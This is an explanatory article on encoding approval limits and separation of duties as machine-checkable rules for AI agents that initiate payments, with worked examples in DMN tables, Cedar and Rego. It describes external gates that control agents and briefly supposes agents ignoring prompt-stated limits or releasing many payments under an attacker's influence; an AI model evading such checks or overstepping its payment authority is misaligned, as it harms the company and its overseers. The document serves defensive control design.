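# Turning approval rules and separation of duties into machine-checkable constraints for payments started by AI agents

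## Approval limits, separation of duties and AI agents that can pay

An approval limit sets how much money a person in an organisation may commit or pay out before someone else has to agree. Separation of duties means that no one person carries out all the steps that would let them commit and hide a fraud or an error. Both are internal controls, the routines an organisation uses to protect its money and keep its books accurate. Until recently, they applied to people. Companies now also connect AI agents, which are language models that can act through software tools, to purchasing, accounting and banking systems. An agent with that access can prepare a payment and, if nothing stops it, release one. The limits that employees used to read in a policy document therefore need a form that software can check before the money leaves.

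### One supplier payment, step by step

Suppose a company needs a replacement pump that costs €18,000, and a site engineer files a request. The company has an authority matrix, a table showing which roles may approve which kinds of spending and up to what amount. Under this matrix, a department head may approve equipment up to €25,000. This limit is called an approval threshold, and a €26,000 pump would also need the finance director's approval. The department head approves the request, and a buyer sends the supplier a purchase order with the item, quantity and price.

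When the pump arrives, a storekeeper checks it and records a receipt. A clerk in accounts payable, the team that handles bills, compares the invoice, which comes separately, with the order and the receipt. If the invoice lists two pumps or no receipt exists, the clerk holds it. This three-way match catches bills for goods that nobody ordered or delivered. It does little against a fraudster who writes in the supplier's name to announce a new bank account, because the goods, the price and the invoice can all be genuine. Payables fraud often starts with such a request, according to *Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI*, a study by PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of a payments news site. A sensible company therefore has a second employee confirm any change of bank details, for instance by calling a number already on file.

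The clerk enters the invoice in the ledger and the payment goes to treasury, where one employee prepares the bank transfer and another releases it. Banks call this maker-checker, or four eyes, and their systems can enforce it by holding a transfer until a second user confirms. At the end of the month, an accountant who had no part in the purchase reconciles the accounts by comparing the bank statement with the ledger line by line and asking about every amount that appears in only one of them.

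Reconciliation can catch a bad payment only after the money has gone. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, tells managers to prioritize controls that prevent bad payments over controls that discover them later. This guidance appears in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), usually called the Green Book. GAO says prevention is generally cheaper and works well against fraud and improper payments.

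### Four duties and the frauds that their separation blocks

Job titles vary between companies, so auditors look at duties instead. GAO lists four duties for managers to divide among different people: authorising a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the assets involved. In a supplier payment, handling the asset means being able to move money out of the bank account, and reconciliation is a large part of the review.

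| Duties in one pair of hands | What that person could do | Who holds them in the pump purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising and handling assets | Approve an invoice from a firm they secretly own, then release the money | Department head approves; treasury pays |
| Authorising and recording | Enter an invoice for goods that never came and approve it | Department head approves; clerk keeps the ledger |
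| Handling assets and recording | Send money to their own account and book it as an ordinary expense | Treasury pays; clerk keeps the ledger |
| Handling assets and reconciling | Take money and mark the unexplained line on the bank statement as settled | Treasury pays; an uninvolved accountant compares the records |

Two people who conspire can still defeat these controls, which is why GAO says that separation of duties reduces the risk of a manager overriding controls but cannot remove it. Some organisations also have too few staff to fill four roles, and GAO asks their management to design another control instead. In a very small firm, the owner might read every bank statement.

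### How the idea entered computing

Computer scientists took up the same problem in the 1970s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder asked how a computer with many users should control what each of them may do. Four of their eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017) reprints for students in *Computer Security Principles*, apply directly to payments.

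Of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, separation of privilege is the closest to maker-checker. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys and no single mistake or betrayal is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit this observation to Roger Needham and give the bank safe-deposit box as an example. Complete mediation means checking authority at every access, which requires a reliable way to identify who is making the request. Least privilege gives each user and program only the rights needed for the job.

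The remaining principle, fail-safe defaults, means that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Engineers now usually call this default deny. The argument for it is that mistakes are easier to notice, because a legitimate user who is refused over a missing permission will complain, while a missing prohibition lets the wrong person through and may never be noticed in normal use.

These principles were general, and much of the security research that followed served military customers, who cared most about secrecy. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that businesses had different needs. A false ledger usually hurts a company more than a leaked one. Their paper led to a workshop that October, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* lists the three elements of their proposal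 as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

The Clark-Wilson model protects data whose correctness matters, such as ledger balances and suppliers' bank details. Users may change these data only by running programs that someone has certified to take them from one valid state to another. A transaction that does this is "well-formed". For example, posting the pump invoice either raises both the recorded expense and the debt to the supplier by €18,000, or changes nothing. The system authenticates every user and keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. The list must follow separation of duties, so that the person who can run "approve invoice" cannot also run "release payment". Whoever certifies a program may not run it. Each program logs enough for an auditor to reconstruct what happened, and a separate procedure checks that the data are valid,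 much as reconciliation does.

The requirement to treat outside data, such as the text of a supplier's invoice, as untrusted is also still useful. A program that takes in such data must either turn it into a valid record or reject it, whatever it contains. A payment proposed by a language model also fits this category.

*Commercial Security*, a text on the website of Cambridge's computer laboratory, illustrates separation of duties with a stockroom. An employee who could both enter new stock and check stock out might make the two records agree and steal the difference. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, challenged the Clark-Wilson model by describing a commercial product widely used to protect financial transactions. The product followed a clear and sensible policy that included separation of duties, but it didn't satisfy the model's rules. The model is therefore more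 useful as a list of questions to ask about a payment system than as a pass-or-fail test.

### What changes when an agent can pay

A language model produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of tools, such as one that creates a payment, and of the fields each tool needs. When the model outputs a request in the agreed format, known as a tool call, ordinary software reads it, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then continues. A tool call to pay for the pump might contain the supplier's number, the invoice number, a bank account and the amount, €18,000.

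Software always sits between the model's text and the bank transfer, and a company can put a check there. The company can also write its limits into the model's instructions, but the model may not follow them. In CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Kenneth Paqvalén, finance chief of the accounting-software company Aptitude, wants controls in the accounting process and "not left to a prompt".

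The old controls cannot be carried over unchanged either, because they rest on unstated assumptions about people, most plainly that one login is one person. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "principal" for whatever a system grants authority to, and called it the unit of accountability. Maker-checker depends on that unit being a person. Suppose a treasury employee's agent prepares a transfer under its own account, and the employee then releases it under a personal login. The system records two users, but only one person was involved. To apply separation of duties here, a company has to look past the login to the accountable person, the human on whose authority the agent acts. PYMNTS describes the extreme case, an agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments, so that whoever gains control of it can do all three. Using a second agent as checker may not help much.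 Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, told CFO Upside that several agents do not necessarily provide independent oversight if they share the same permissions or weaknesses.

The old controls also work partly because people are slow. A threshold of €25,000 limits each payment but not the total. An employee who tried to get around it with forty small invoices would need time, and colleagues would have a chance to become suspicious. Software can submit forty payments in seconds, either through a fault or under an attacker's influence. Month-end reconciliation then comes too late because, as GAO points out, a control that detects errors is only as good as the speed of the correction. Approval controls were under strain even before agents were involved. In a survey by PYMNTS Intelligence and the payments vendor Bottomline, 12% of 150 US treasury and finance executives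 strongly agreed that their approval controls kept pace with the speed and volume of payments.

A clerk who has paid the same supplier for years may notice an oddly round sum or an unfamiliar letterhead and call to check, even though no policy mentions letterheads. GAO says automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones. That is surely right for fixed calculations such as the three-way match, but it may not hold for language models. In a survey of 270 finance chiefs by the software vendor Datarails, reported in ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop*, 56% had seen AI give colleagues different answers to the same prompt on the same data. Two thirds named confident answers from incorrect data as their most common frustration. Automation may still help prevent fraud. PYMNTS Intelligence found that 65% of teams with at least partly automated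 verification stopped nine in ten fraud attempts or more before a loss, although this correlation doesn't show that the automation was the cause.

Finally, staff know of exceptions that are not written down. Accounts payable staff may know, for example, that the rent is paid without a purchase order. An agent following the written policy would block the rent, while an agent told only to allow "usual exceptions" might also pay many other bills that lack a purchase order. The research firm Gartner, in IT-Online's *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (2026), advises purchasing departments to write down how experienced buyers handle exceptions, and when they escalate, before expanding the use of agents.

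### How far companies let agents go in 2026

The available figures suggest that AI still runs few finance workflows with little human input. The largest survey, Forrester Consulting's *Building An AI-Ready Finance Function* (2026), covered 1,279 finance decision-makers in 11 markets in early 2026. On average, they reported that AI carried out simple or pre-configured tasks in 63% of core finance workflows and ran 11% with minimal human input. They expected the 11% to rise to 16% within twelve months. Airwallex, which sells payment and finance software, commissioned the study and so has an interest in its findings.

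Other surveys have found similar results. PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) reports that 80% of finance teams used generative AI for cash flow management, up from 16% a year earlier, but only 5% used agents for it, compared with 6% in 2025. PYMNTS Intelligence's *How Agentic AI Went From Zero to CFO Test Runs* (2025) surveyed 60 finance chiefs of US firms with revenues of at least $1 billion. It reports that none would give an agent both full access to company data and permission to execute transactions, and only five (8.3%) would allow even moderate autonomy.

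These surveys count workflows, teams and opinions rather than payments, so they cannot show how often an agent releases money without a person's consent. Statements by individual companies are more specific. Jake Shuster, finance chief of the healthcare company Garner Health, told CFO Upside that his team uses Anthropic's model Claude to generate bank reconciliations and the monthly close, with four accountants for nearly 750 employees. Reconciliation should catch everyone else's mistakes, so giving that work to an agent matters even if the agent never pays a bill. Paqvalén would want a person to approve AI-prepared journal entries before he considered more autonomy. Berkon would let an AI system prepare or initiate a payment request, but that permission would not include authority to approve and execute it. Berkon would also keep human approval or several independent authorisations for large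 or unusual sums.

In March and April 2026, Gartner surveyed 213 procurement executives at organisations with at least $500 million in revenue, and 18% had fully defined when AI may act alone and when a human must approve. This was the lowest of the survey's seven measures of readiness, IT-Online reports.

### The order of work

Deciding which payments an agent may make starts with the written policy on who may spend what. Each statement in the policy has to become a rule that a computer can evaluate to allow a payment, refuse it or ask for approval. Engineers then write the rules in a policy language, a formal language for access decisions. Separation of duties and limits on running totals take extra work because the decision depends on who did what earlier and how much has already been spent. Language models can help translate the policy into rules, provided that someone tests the result.

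The check must run in a gate, a component outside the model that evaluates each tool call before it takes effect, using facts the agent cannot alter. When a rule requires human approval, that approval must cover only one exact payment. Staff, suppliers and thresholds change, so the company must maintain the rules from the first day. It must also measure how often the gate allows calls that the policy forbids and how often it blocks calls that the policy permits.

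## Turning a written approval policy into decidable rules

A rule is decidable here if a computer with access to named data fields reaches the same answer every time. "Payments over €25,000 need the finance director" nearly meets that standard, but "Use good judgment with new suppliers" is far from it. Most written policies mix both kinds of sentence and leave a good deal out, because their readers could always ask a colleague. The consultancy Thoughtworks argues that before agents spend money, companies therefore need to decide which judgments should stay with people, as well as translate the approval matrix into code.

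### Collecting the rules and listing the actions

The authority matrix is the obvious place to start, but other sources usually contain limits too. The accounting system has its own approval settings, perhaps entered years ago by someone who has since left. The bank mandate sets out who may release transfers, and supplier contracts fix deposits and payment dates. Finding habitual exceptions, such as rent paid without a purchase order, requires interviewing the accounts payable staff or searching last year's payments for policy breaches. These sources will sometimes conflict. If the matrix limits the accounts payable manager to €25,000 but the bank lets the same person release €50,000, the finance director has to choose between them, rather than the engineer, because the choice sets company policy.

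The next step is to list every action the agent's tools make possible. Tools that change records need as much attention as tools that move money, because the rules depend on those records. For example, if the agent may pay an invoice when the order and the receipt match it, and can also record receipts, it can create the match itself. A tool that marks a vendor as approved, edits a purchase order or raises someone's approval limit creates the same problem. The list should include these actions even where default deny would block them, so that a person has made a decision about each one.

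Comparing the rules with the list of tools also exposes rules that cannot work. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a program that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, and examines the draft rules that a language model produced along the way. One policy clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The draft rule blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could proceed. Another draft required the user's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status. Others relied on an argument, such as an amount, that the tool did not have. Structural defects of this kind affected 37% of the draft rules for an airline's policy and 13% for a retailer's. People can make the same mistakes, for example by writing "The agent must not open an invoice until it has matched it",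 which makes matching impossible.

For each rule, the team then writes down the actor, the action, the object, the condition and the data field that proves the condition. The data field usually causes the most trouble. For example, a former rule in the Scottish Public Pensions Agency's *Scheme of Financial Delegation 2018* let a nominated deputy authorise spending up to the chief executive's limit when the chief executive was absent. People in an office can see whether the chief executive is away, but a gate can apply the rule only if somebody records the absence and the nomination, with dates.

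### Sorting the rules

Once the data fields are written down, each rule goes into one of three groups: decidable now, decidable once data exist, or needing human judgment. The SPPA rule becomes decidable once someone keeps the record. Lift Schools, an English school trust, has a rule that sends all spending outside the approved budget to the chief financial officer. That rule becomes decidable once every order has a budget code and every code has a current balance.

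Human judgment remains necessary where a condition is open to interpretation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of checks on agents, distinguishes between conditions that can be checked against data and conditions, such as "contains personal information", that only a fallible judge can evaluate. A language model can act as that judge, but it will sometimes be wrong, and adding database fields won't prevent those errors.

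In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of a policy ordinary program code can enforce. They sorted the written requirements for a customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. Code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 requirements that concerned the agent's behaviour. All but five of those 93 needed only simple measures, most often a comparison between the tool call and a record. The other 33 concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. None of the three agents handled a company's finances, and a language model wrote the medical policy, so the 74% is only a rough guide. Payment policies probably need more of the complex checks, for separation of duties and running totals.

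The inventory also needs to list the policy sentences that do not become rules, with the name of the person who will deal with each, because a gate that checks formal rules will not enforce them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate that gives a mathematical proof that each decision follows the formal rules. The proofs cover only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce, and they cannot detect a rule that somebody left out or wrote down wrongly.

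### The invented company's policy, before and after

An invented company supplies the worked examples from here on. Its finance team first wrote this policy for an agent that pays suppliers:

> The agent may pay invoices under €2,000 per purchase from normal suppliers. Payments over €2,000 need a manager, and large ones need the finance director. Urgent payments may go out first and get approval afterwards. Staff must not approve their own purchases.

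An invoice for exactly €2,000 is neither under nor over €2,000, so the policy doesn't cover it. Suppliers often charge round sums, and real organisations publish approval matrices with the same gap. The *Financial Approval Matrix* (2022) of New West End Company, which represents businesses in London's West End, assigns electronic payments "Over £50,000" to the head of finance or the chief executive and those "Under £50,000" to the finance manager, but doesn't assign payments of exactly £50,000 to anyone.

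The same matrix has a wider gap for purchase orders under a signed contract. Its bands jump from "Under £25,000" to "£50,000 to £100,000", so a £30,000 order has no approver. A £3,000 order falls into two rows, one for budget holders and one for directors or the head of finance. A supplier contract worth exactly £50,000 also falls into two bands, one requiring the chief executive or the head of finance and the other requiring both. Staff can settle such cases with a phone call. A gate that denies by default would refuse the £30,000 order, and a gate that accepts any matching row would allow the £50,000 contract with one signature when the company may have wanted two.

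The invented policy also doesn't say whether its limit includes tax. An invoice for €1,900 plus 21% VAT comes to €2,299, so the agent may pay it alone if the limit excludes tax but not if the limit includes it. Great Western Hospitals' *Scheme of Delegation Limits 2022/23* (2022) states its limits without VAT, while Betsi Cadwaladr University Health Board's *Scheme of Financial Delegation*, from the health service in Wales, includes VAT whether or not the board can recover it. Either approach works, as long as the gate checks the invoice total with VAT when the limit includes it and without VAT when the limit excludes it.

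The Welsh scheme is otherwise unusually careful. It specifies that "up to" includes the figure and "below" does not. For general expenditure, it uses the highest of the individual order, the annual order value and the total contract value, so a service at £3,000 a month counts as at least £36,000. But it describes "Below £1m" as amounts up to £999,999, which, taken literally, leaves £999,999.50 without an approver.

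The invented company settles these points in a short list of definitions. "Amount" means the total in euros, including VAT, that leaves the bank for one invoice. For foreign invoices, the system converts at the European Central Bank's reference rate for the previous working day. "Up to" a figure includes that figure. People can get around a limit on each payment by splitting invoices, which Lift Schools forbids its staff to do. The invented company guards against this by also capping totals. Its finished rule sheet has five rules.

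| Rule | Actor | Action and object | Condition | Data that prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Agent | Releases a payment alone | Up to €2,000, to an approved vendor, when invoice, order and receipt match | Invoice total; vendor status; order and receipt records |
| (b) | Staff | Approve every other payment | Up to €25,000: accounts payable manager or finance director. Up to €100,000: finance director. Above that: finance director and chief financial officer | Invoice total; list of who holds each role; approval records |
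| (c) | Anyone | May not approve a payment | If they requested it, or if they changed the vendor's bank details in the last 90 days | Identities of requester and approver; dated log of bank-detail changes |
| (d) | Agent | Keeps its lone releases within totals | €20,000 a day, and €5,000 per vendor in 30 days | History of payments that the agent released alone |
| (e) | Agent | May propose changes of bank details but not apply them | Always | Name of the tool in the call |

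The company can evaluate (a), (b) and (e) from records it already keeps. Rule (d) becomes decidable once the ledger marks which payments the agent released without a person. Rule (c) takes longer because when someone changes a bank account in the vendor file, the new number overwrites the old one and the system does not store who made the change. The company can start a log today, but for the first 90 days an empty log cannot rule out changes made before logging began. During that time, someone has to reconstruct earlier changes from emails, or the gate has to refuse payments whose history is unknown.

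Rules (b) and (c) also create a deadlock when the finance director requests a payment of €60,000, because (b) requires the finance director's approval and (c) forbids it. Nobody can approve the payment, so default deny blocks it. This is safe but inconvenient when the bill is genuine. The company accepts this until the board names a substitute, whose appointment will need a dated record, as the appointment of the SPPA's deputy did.

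Rule (c) is also narrower than some real rules. Lift Schools withdraws authority from anyone with "a pecuniary or other interest" in the spending. A gate can compare two employee numbers, but it cannot detect that the approver's brother-in-law owns the vendor. A register of interests would make that rule decidable only for the interests people declare.

### Finding gaps and overlaps in a decision table

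A decision table lets software check rules for gaps. Each column is an input or an output, and each row is a rule that applies when all its input conditions hold. The table below covers (a), (b) and (d) and determines who must agree to a payment. "Routine" means that the vendor is approved, the three documents match and the payment keeps the agent's totals within (d). The draft column contains typical errors.

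| Row | Amount in the draft | Amount after repair | Routine? | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under €2,000 | Up to €2,000 | Yes | Nobody: the agent releases alone |
| 2 | Over €2,000, up to €25,000 | Unchanged | Either | Accounts payable manager or finance director |
| 3 | €25,000 to €100,000 | Over €25,000, up to €100,000 | Either | Finance director |
| 4 | Over €100,000 | Unchanged | Either | Finance director and chief financial officer |
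| 5 | Missing | Up to €2,000 | No | Accounts payable manager or finance director |

In *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables*, Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2016) find overlaps and gaps by treating each row of a table as a rectangle. Here, one side of the rectangle is the range of amounts the row covers, and the other is the answer or answers to "Routine?" it covers. Two rows overlap where their rectangles share space, and a gap is any space that no rectangle covers. With a third input column the rectangles become boxes, and the method extends to any number of columns.

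The algorithm sorts the amounts at which a row begins or ends and moves a line along them. It lists the rows the line crosses at each point, then repeats the procedure on the next column for those rows only. In the draft, the line crosses only row 1 below €2,000, and row 1 covers only routine payments, so the algorithm reports a gap for small payments that are not routine. These would otherwise have reached neither the agent nor a person. At exactly €2,000 the line crosses no row, which is a second gap. At exactly €25,000 it crosses rows 2 and 3, and the algorithm reports an overlap.

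Calvanese and colleagues built tables of rules from lending data and planted errors in a tenth of the rows. On the largest table, with 1,496 rules and seven columns, finding the gaps took about 18 seconds and finding the overlaps took 31, using a single core of an ordinary processor. With around 500 rules and three columns, each search took less than a third of a second. An authority matrix with a few dozen rows is much smaller, so a company can run the check after every edit.

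Commercial tools offer similar checks. In an example from the modelling-software vendor Sparx Systems, the check reported a gap because the author had typed (580..600], which excludes 580, instead of [580..600], which includes it. Few human reviewers would spot the wrong bracket in a long table. The check can prove that every payment matches exactly one row, but it can't detect that a row names the wrong approver.

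### What DMN does when several rows match

Decision Model and Notation (DMN) is a standard for decision tables from the Object Management Group (OMG). OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2024) lists formal versions from 1.0 in 2015 to 1.5 in August 2024. Every DMN table has a hit policy, which determines the result when more than one row matches. The draft's rules overlap at exactly €25,000, so the hit policy would determine the result for a payment of that amount.

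| Hit policy | Meaning | Result for €25,000 in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unique (the default) | Only one row may match | An error in the table |
| Any | Several rows may match if their outputs are equal | Undefined, because the outputs differ |
| First | The first matching row in the table counts | Accounts payable manager or finance director |
| Priority | The output that ranks highest on a separate list counts | Finance director, if the list runs from strict to lenient |
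| Collect | The table returns all matching outputs, or for numbers their sum, count, minimum or maximum | Both outputs |

First always produces an answer, but the answer depends on the order of the rows. If someone sorts the draft with the largest amounts on top, the approver for €25,000 changes although no limit has. The DMN text that Red Hat reproduces in the task list for its rule engine Drools says that First is "not considered good practice" for this reason. Automatic checks may not help, since Trisotech's *Model Validation* says that its table analysis covers only Unique, Any and Priority tables.

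The First and Priority hit policies also become unpredictable when some inputs have not arrived, according to a comment in OMG's *DMN 1.4 RTF*, a collection of issues raised about the standard. A lenient row lower in the table may match before the data for a stricter row are available. In a payment system, the late input could be the goods receipt, or the log entry showing that the approver changed the vendor's bank account yesterday.

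Unique best fits the invented company's table, since the repaired amounts don't overlap and any later overlap will cause an error. Priority is more useful for combining prohibitions from several tables, with "refuse" ranked above "ask for approval" and "ask" above "allow". Not every engine supports Priority, and Camunda's *Decision table hit policy* lists only Unique, Any, First, Rule order and Collect. A company on such an engine can number its outcomes by strictness, starting at 0 for "allow", and have Collect return the maximum, which is the strictest outcome.

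When no row matches, a table returns its default output or, if none is set, an empty value called null, according to OMG's description of the semantics. In DMN's expression language, FEEL, null can mean either missing data or an error during evaluation, as Amer, Athira C and Shaji (2025) explain on IBM's community site. DMN 1.6, which OMG published as a beta in September 2024, adds a variant of FEEL that gives null a single meaning. With either variant, the gate must treat null as a refusal. The company leaves the default output empty because a default of "refuse" would make a gap look like a deliberate decision, and because OMG does not allow a default in a table declared complete. It then runs the gap check, and the gate turns any remaining null into a refusal and an alert.

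### Vague terms: a proxy or a person

"Urgent" and "normal supplier" still need definitions. Policies keep such terms because people can apply them well enough, and AI safety specialists use them too. Of the 80 agent safety tests that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 19 gave the agent only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the key word, and 49 gave no safety instructions.

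One remedy is a proxy, an exact condition that stands in for the vague one. The company could define a payment as urgent when it is due within two working days and the contract contains a late fee. A gate can check this instantly and will treat every supplier alike, but the proxy will sometimes misclassify a payment. A plumber who needs a deposit before repairing a burst pipe may have no contract, so the gate would not count the payment as urgent. A fraudster who knows the test can make a payment count as urgent by putting tomorrow's due date on an invoice from a supplier whose contract has a late fee. Hong and colleagues give an example from customer service, where a policy forbade an agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Code cannot judge what counts as asking, but it can block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation".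 They describe this version as weaker but more precise. It would also deny compensation to a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

The alternative is to send the case to a person. SPPA's *Scheme of Financial Delegation* (2024) requires prior approval from a Scottish Government finance official for "novel, contentious or repercussive" transactions, even when they are within delegated limits. "Repercussive" means roughly that the payment could set a costly precedent for other public bodies. No data field captures that, but an experienced official may recognise it at once. However, human review takes time. If the invented company received 600 invoices a month and the finance director spent ten minutes reviewing each of a tenth of them, the reviews would take ten hours a month, and suppliers would wait whenever the director was away. Two directors might also decide the same case differently.

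Even a rule that sends a payment to a person for a decision needs an exact trigger. If the agent decides whether a payment is novel, the control depends on the model's judgment, which the gate was supposed to replace. Thoughtworks suggests extra verification for new suppliers, long-term contracts, transactions with sensitive data and unusual changes in purchasing patterns. It is easy to test whether a supplier is new, but an "unusual change" must be defined, for example as an invoice for more than twice the vendor's average over the past year.

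Crude triggers are acceptable here because their mistakes mostly add review time. A proxy that adds a human check can be broad, although it will still miss some cases, but one that removes a check must be narrow and rely on data that neither the agent nor the supplier can alter. The company applied this test to both of its vague terms. "Normal supplier" became "approved vendor" in (a), a status that only the purchasing department can set. For "urgent", the company found no test that it would trust to release money before anyone had approved it, so it deleted the exception. Urgent payments now follow (a) to (d) like all others but go to the top of the approver's queue, so marking a fraudulent invoice above €2,000 as urgent only makes the accounts payable manager look at it sooner.

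## Writing roles and thresholds in a policy language

A policy language separates the rules from the payment software. The gate sends the details of each proposed payment to an engine, the engine evaluates the stored rules, and the gate acts on the result. A company can then change a threshold without reprogramming the payment system. The invented company writes its rules in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and also writes the threshold rule in Rego, the language of the rule engine Open Policy Agent (OPA).

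### What a request contains

A request to Cedar has four parts: the principal who wants to act, the action, the resource it affects and the context. When the company's agent tries to pay an invoice, the principal is the agent, the action is releasing a payment and the resource is the payment. The context holds circumstances, such as the approvals collected so far. The engine also receives stored facts about the entities involved, such as the vendor's status.

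AWS explains in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that a language model cannot alter a customer's tier when it comes from a signed login token, but the model supplies the order quantity in its tool call. The company's gate therefore takes the vendor's status and the three-way match result from the company's own records.

A role-based rule tests which job someone holds, as in `principal in Role::"finance-director"`. When the company appoints a new finance director, it updates the list of role holders without changing the rule. An attribute-based rule compares a property with a value, as in `resource.amountCents <= 200000`. A relationship-based rule tests a link between two particular things. Rule (c) needs this kind of test because `principal == resource.requester` is true only for the person who requested that payment. Payment rules usually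 combine these tests.

Rules that only say who may use which tool are probably too weak for payments. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) replayed simulated tool calls and turned a fifth of the eligible ones into misuse. Allowing or denying whole tools blocked none of the misuse. Limits on arguments and call budgets blocked 60%, and the strictest setting, which added approvals, blocked 68%. As the rules tightened, the share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 13% and then to 7%. The calls were mostly file, shell and network commands, so these percentages don't apply to payments, but a rule that ignores the amount would likewise miss an excessive payment made with a permitted tool.

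### Getting three outcomes from two

The company's gate needs three outcomes. "Allow" lets the payment go out, "refuse" blocks it even if someone would approve it, and "ask for approval" holds it until the required people approve. Sigdel and Baral's design has these three and a fourth, "transform", which alters a call before it runs. "Transform" is of little use in a payment gate because an altered amount would no longer match the invoice.

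Cedar returns only Allow or Deny. To get the third outcome, a request for approval, the company could label some prohibitions "ask" using annotations, which Cedar ignores during evaluation. When Cedar denies a payment, it reports which rules determined the denial, and the gate can request approval if all of them are labeled "ask". If no rule determined the denial, Cedar denied the payment by default, and the gate refuses it. The drawback is that part of the policy sits in the gate's code, where Cedar's analysis tools cannot examine it.

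The company chose to send two requests instead. The first checks whether the agent may release the payment alone. If Cedar denies it, the gate sends a second request as if every possible approver had signed. If Cedar allows the second request, human approval could release the payment, so the gate requests human approval. If Cedar denies it, no signature would help, and the gate refuses the payment. Once people have approved, the gate repeats the second request with the real signatures.

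### Rules (a), (b) and (e) in Cedar

Amounts are whole cents, so €2,000 is 200000. The gate converts foreign invoices first and labels the result "EUR".

```
// Rule (a): the agent releases small, routine payments alone.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"payables",
  action == Action::"releaseAlone",
  resource is Payment
)
when {
  resource.currency == "EUR" &&
  resource.amountCents > 0 &&
  resource.amountCents <= 200000 &&   // "up to" includes 2,000.00
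  resource.vendor.approved &&         // from the vendor file
  resource.documentsMatch             // invoice, order, receipt
};

// Rule (b): other payments need signatures. The gate fills
// approvedAs with the roles in which staff have approved.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"payables",
  action == Action::"releaseApproved",
  resource is Payment
)
when {
  resource.currency == "EUR" &&
  resource.amountCents > 0 &&
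  (
    // up to 25,000: either of two roles
    (resource.amountCents <= 2500000 &&
     context.approvedAs.containsAny(["ap-manager", "finance-director"])) ||
    // up to 100,000: finance director
    (resource.amountCents <= 10000000 &&
     context.approvedAs.contains("finance-director")) ||
    // any amount: both signatures
    context.approvedAs.containsAll(["finance-director", "cfo"])
  )
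};

// Rule (e): agents may propose new bank details, never apply them.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"payables",
  action == Action::"proposeBankChange",
  resource is Vendor
);
forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"applyBankChange",
  resource
);
```

Default deny already blocks an agent from applying a bank change. The `forbid` rule is there in case someone later writes a permit that is too broad. It tests only the principal, action and resource, with no `when` clause, and according to Cedar's documentation those tests can never raise an error.

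### The threshold again in Rego

Rego can return any value, including text, so it needs no second request.

```
package payments

# Refuse whatever the rules below do not cover.
default decision := "refuse"

# Both other outcomes need a usable amount.
valid if {
    input.payment.currency == "EUR"
    input.payment.amount_cents > 0
}

# Rule (a)
alone if {
    valid
    input.payment.amount_cents <= 200000
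    input.payment.vendor_approved == true
    input.payment.documents_match == true
}

decision := "allow" if alone

# Rule (b): a person must agree to every other valid payment.
decision := "ask" if {
    valid
    not alone
}
```

All lines inside a pair of braces must hold. Without the line `not alone`, both decisions could apply at once, and Rego would stop with an error. A fuller version could return the list of required approvers along with "ask".

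### Three payments, step by step

For a €2,000.00 payment to an approved vendor whose invoice, order and receipt match, the gate sends 200000 cents with the action `releaseAlone`. Rule (a) matches the agent, the action and the type of resource, and all its conditions hold, including 200000 <= 200000. No prohibition applies, so Cedar returns Allow and lists rule (a) as the reason. In Rego, `alone` is true and the decision is "allow".

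At €2,000.01, the comparison 200001 <= 200000 is false. Rule (b) concerns a different action, so no permit applies and Cedar returns Deny with an empty list of reasons. The gate then sends `releaseApproved` with all three signatures. The first alternative in rule (b) holds, Cedar returns Allow, and the gate asks for approval. By repeating the request with smaller sets of signatures, the gate finds that the accounts payable manager's signature alone is enough. In Rego, `valid` is true and `alone` is not, so the decision is "ask".

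The third payment has no currency field, so rule (a) fails with an error when Cedar evaluates `resource.currency`. Cedar skips a rule that fails, so no permit remains and the result is Deny. Rule (b) fails in the same way on the second request, and the gate refuses the payment. Cedar also reports the errors, so the company can see that its data are faulty. In Rego, a missing field raises no error. It makes `valid` undefined, which leaves "allow" and "ask" undefined too, so the default, "refuse", applies. Without the default line, Rego would return no decision.

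Cedar was safe here because the failing rules were permits. Suppose an engineer had permitted all payments and tried to hold large ones back with this prohibition:

```
forbid (principal is Agent, action == Action::"releaseAlone", resource)
when { resource.currency == "EUR" && resource.amountCents > 200000 };
```

If the currency is missing, Cedar skips the prohibition and a payment of any size goes out. A large payment labelled "USD" also gets through, without an error. A safer prohibition blocks the release unless the payment has a currency field, the currency is euros and the amount is within the limit. Cedar's `has` operator tests whether a field exists.

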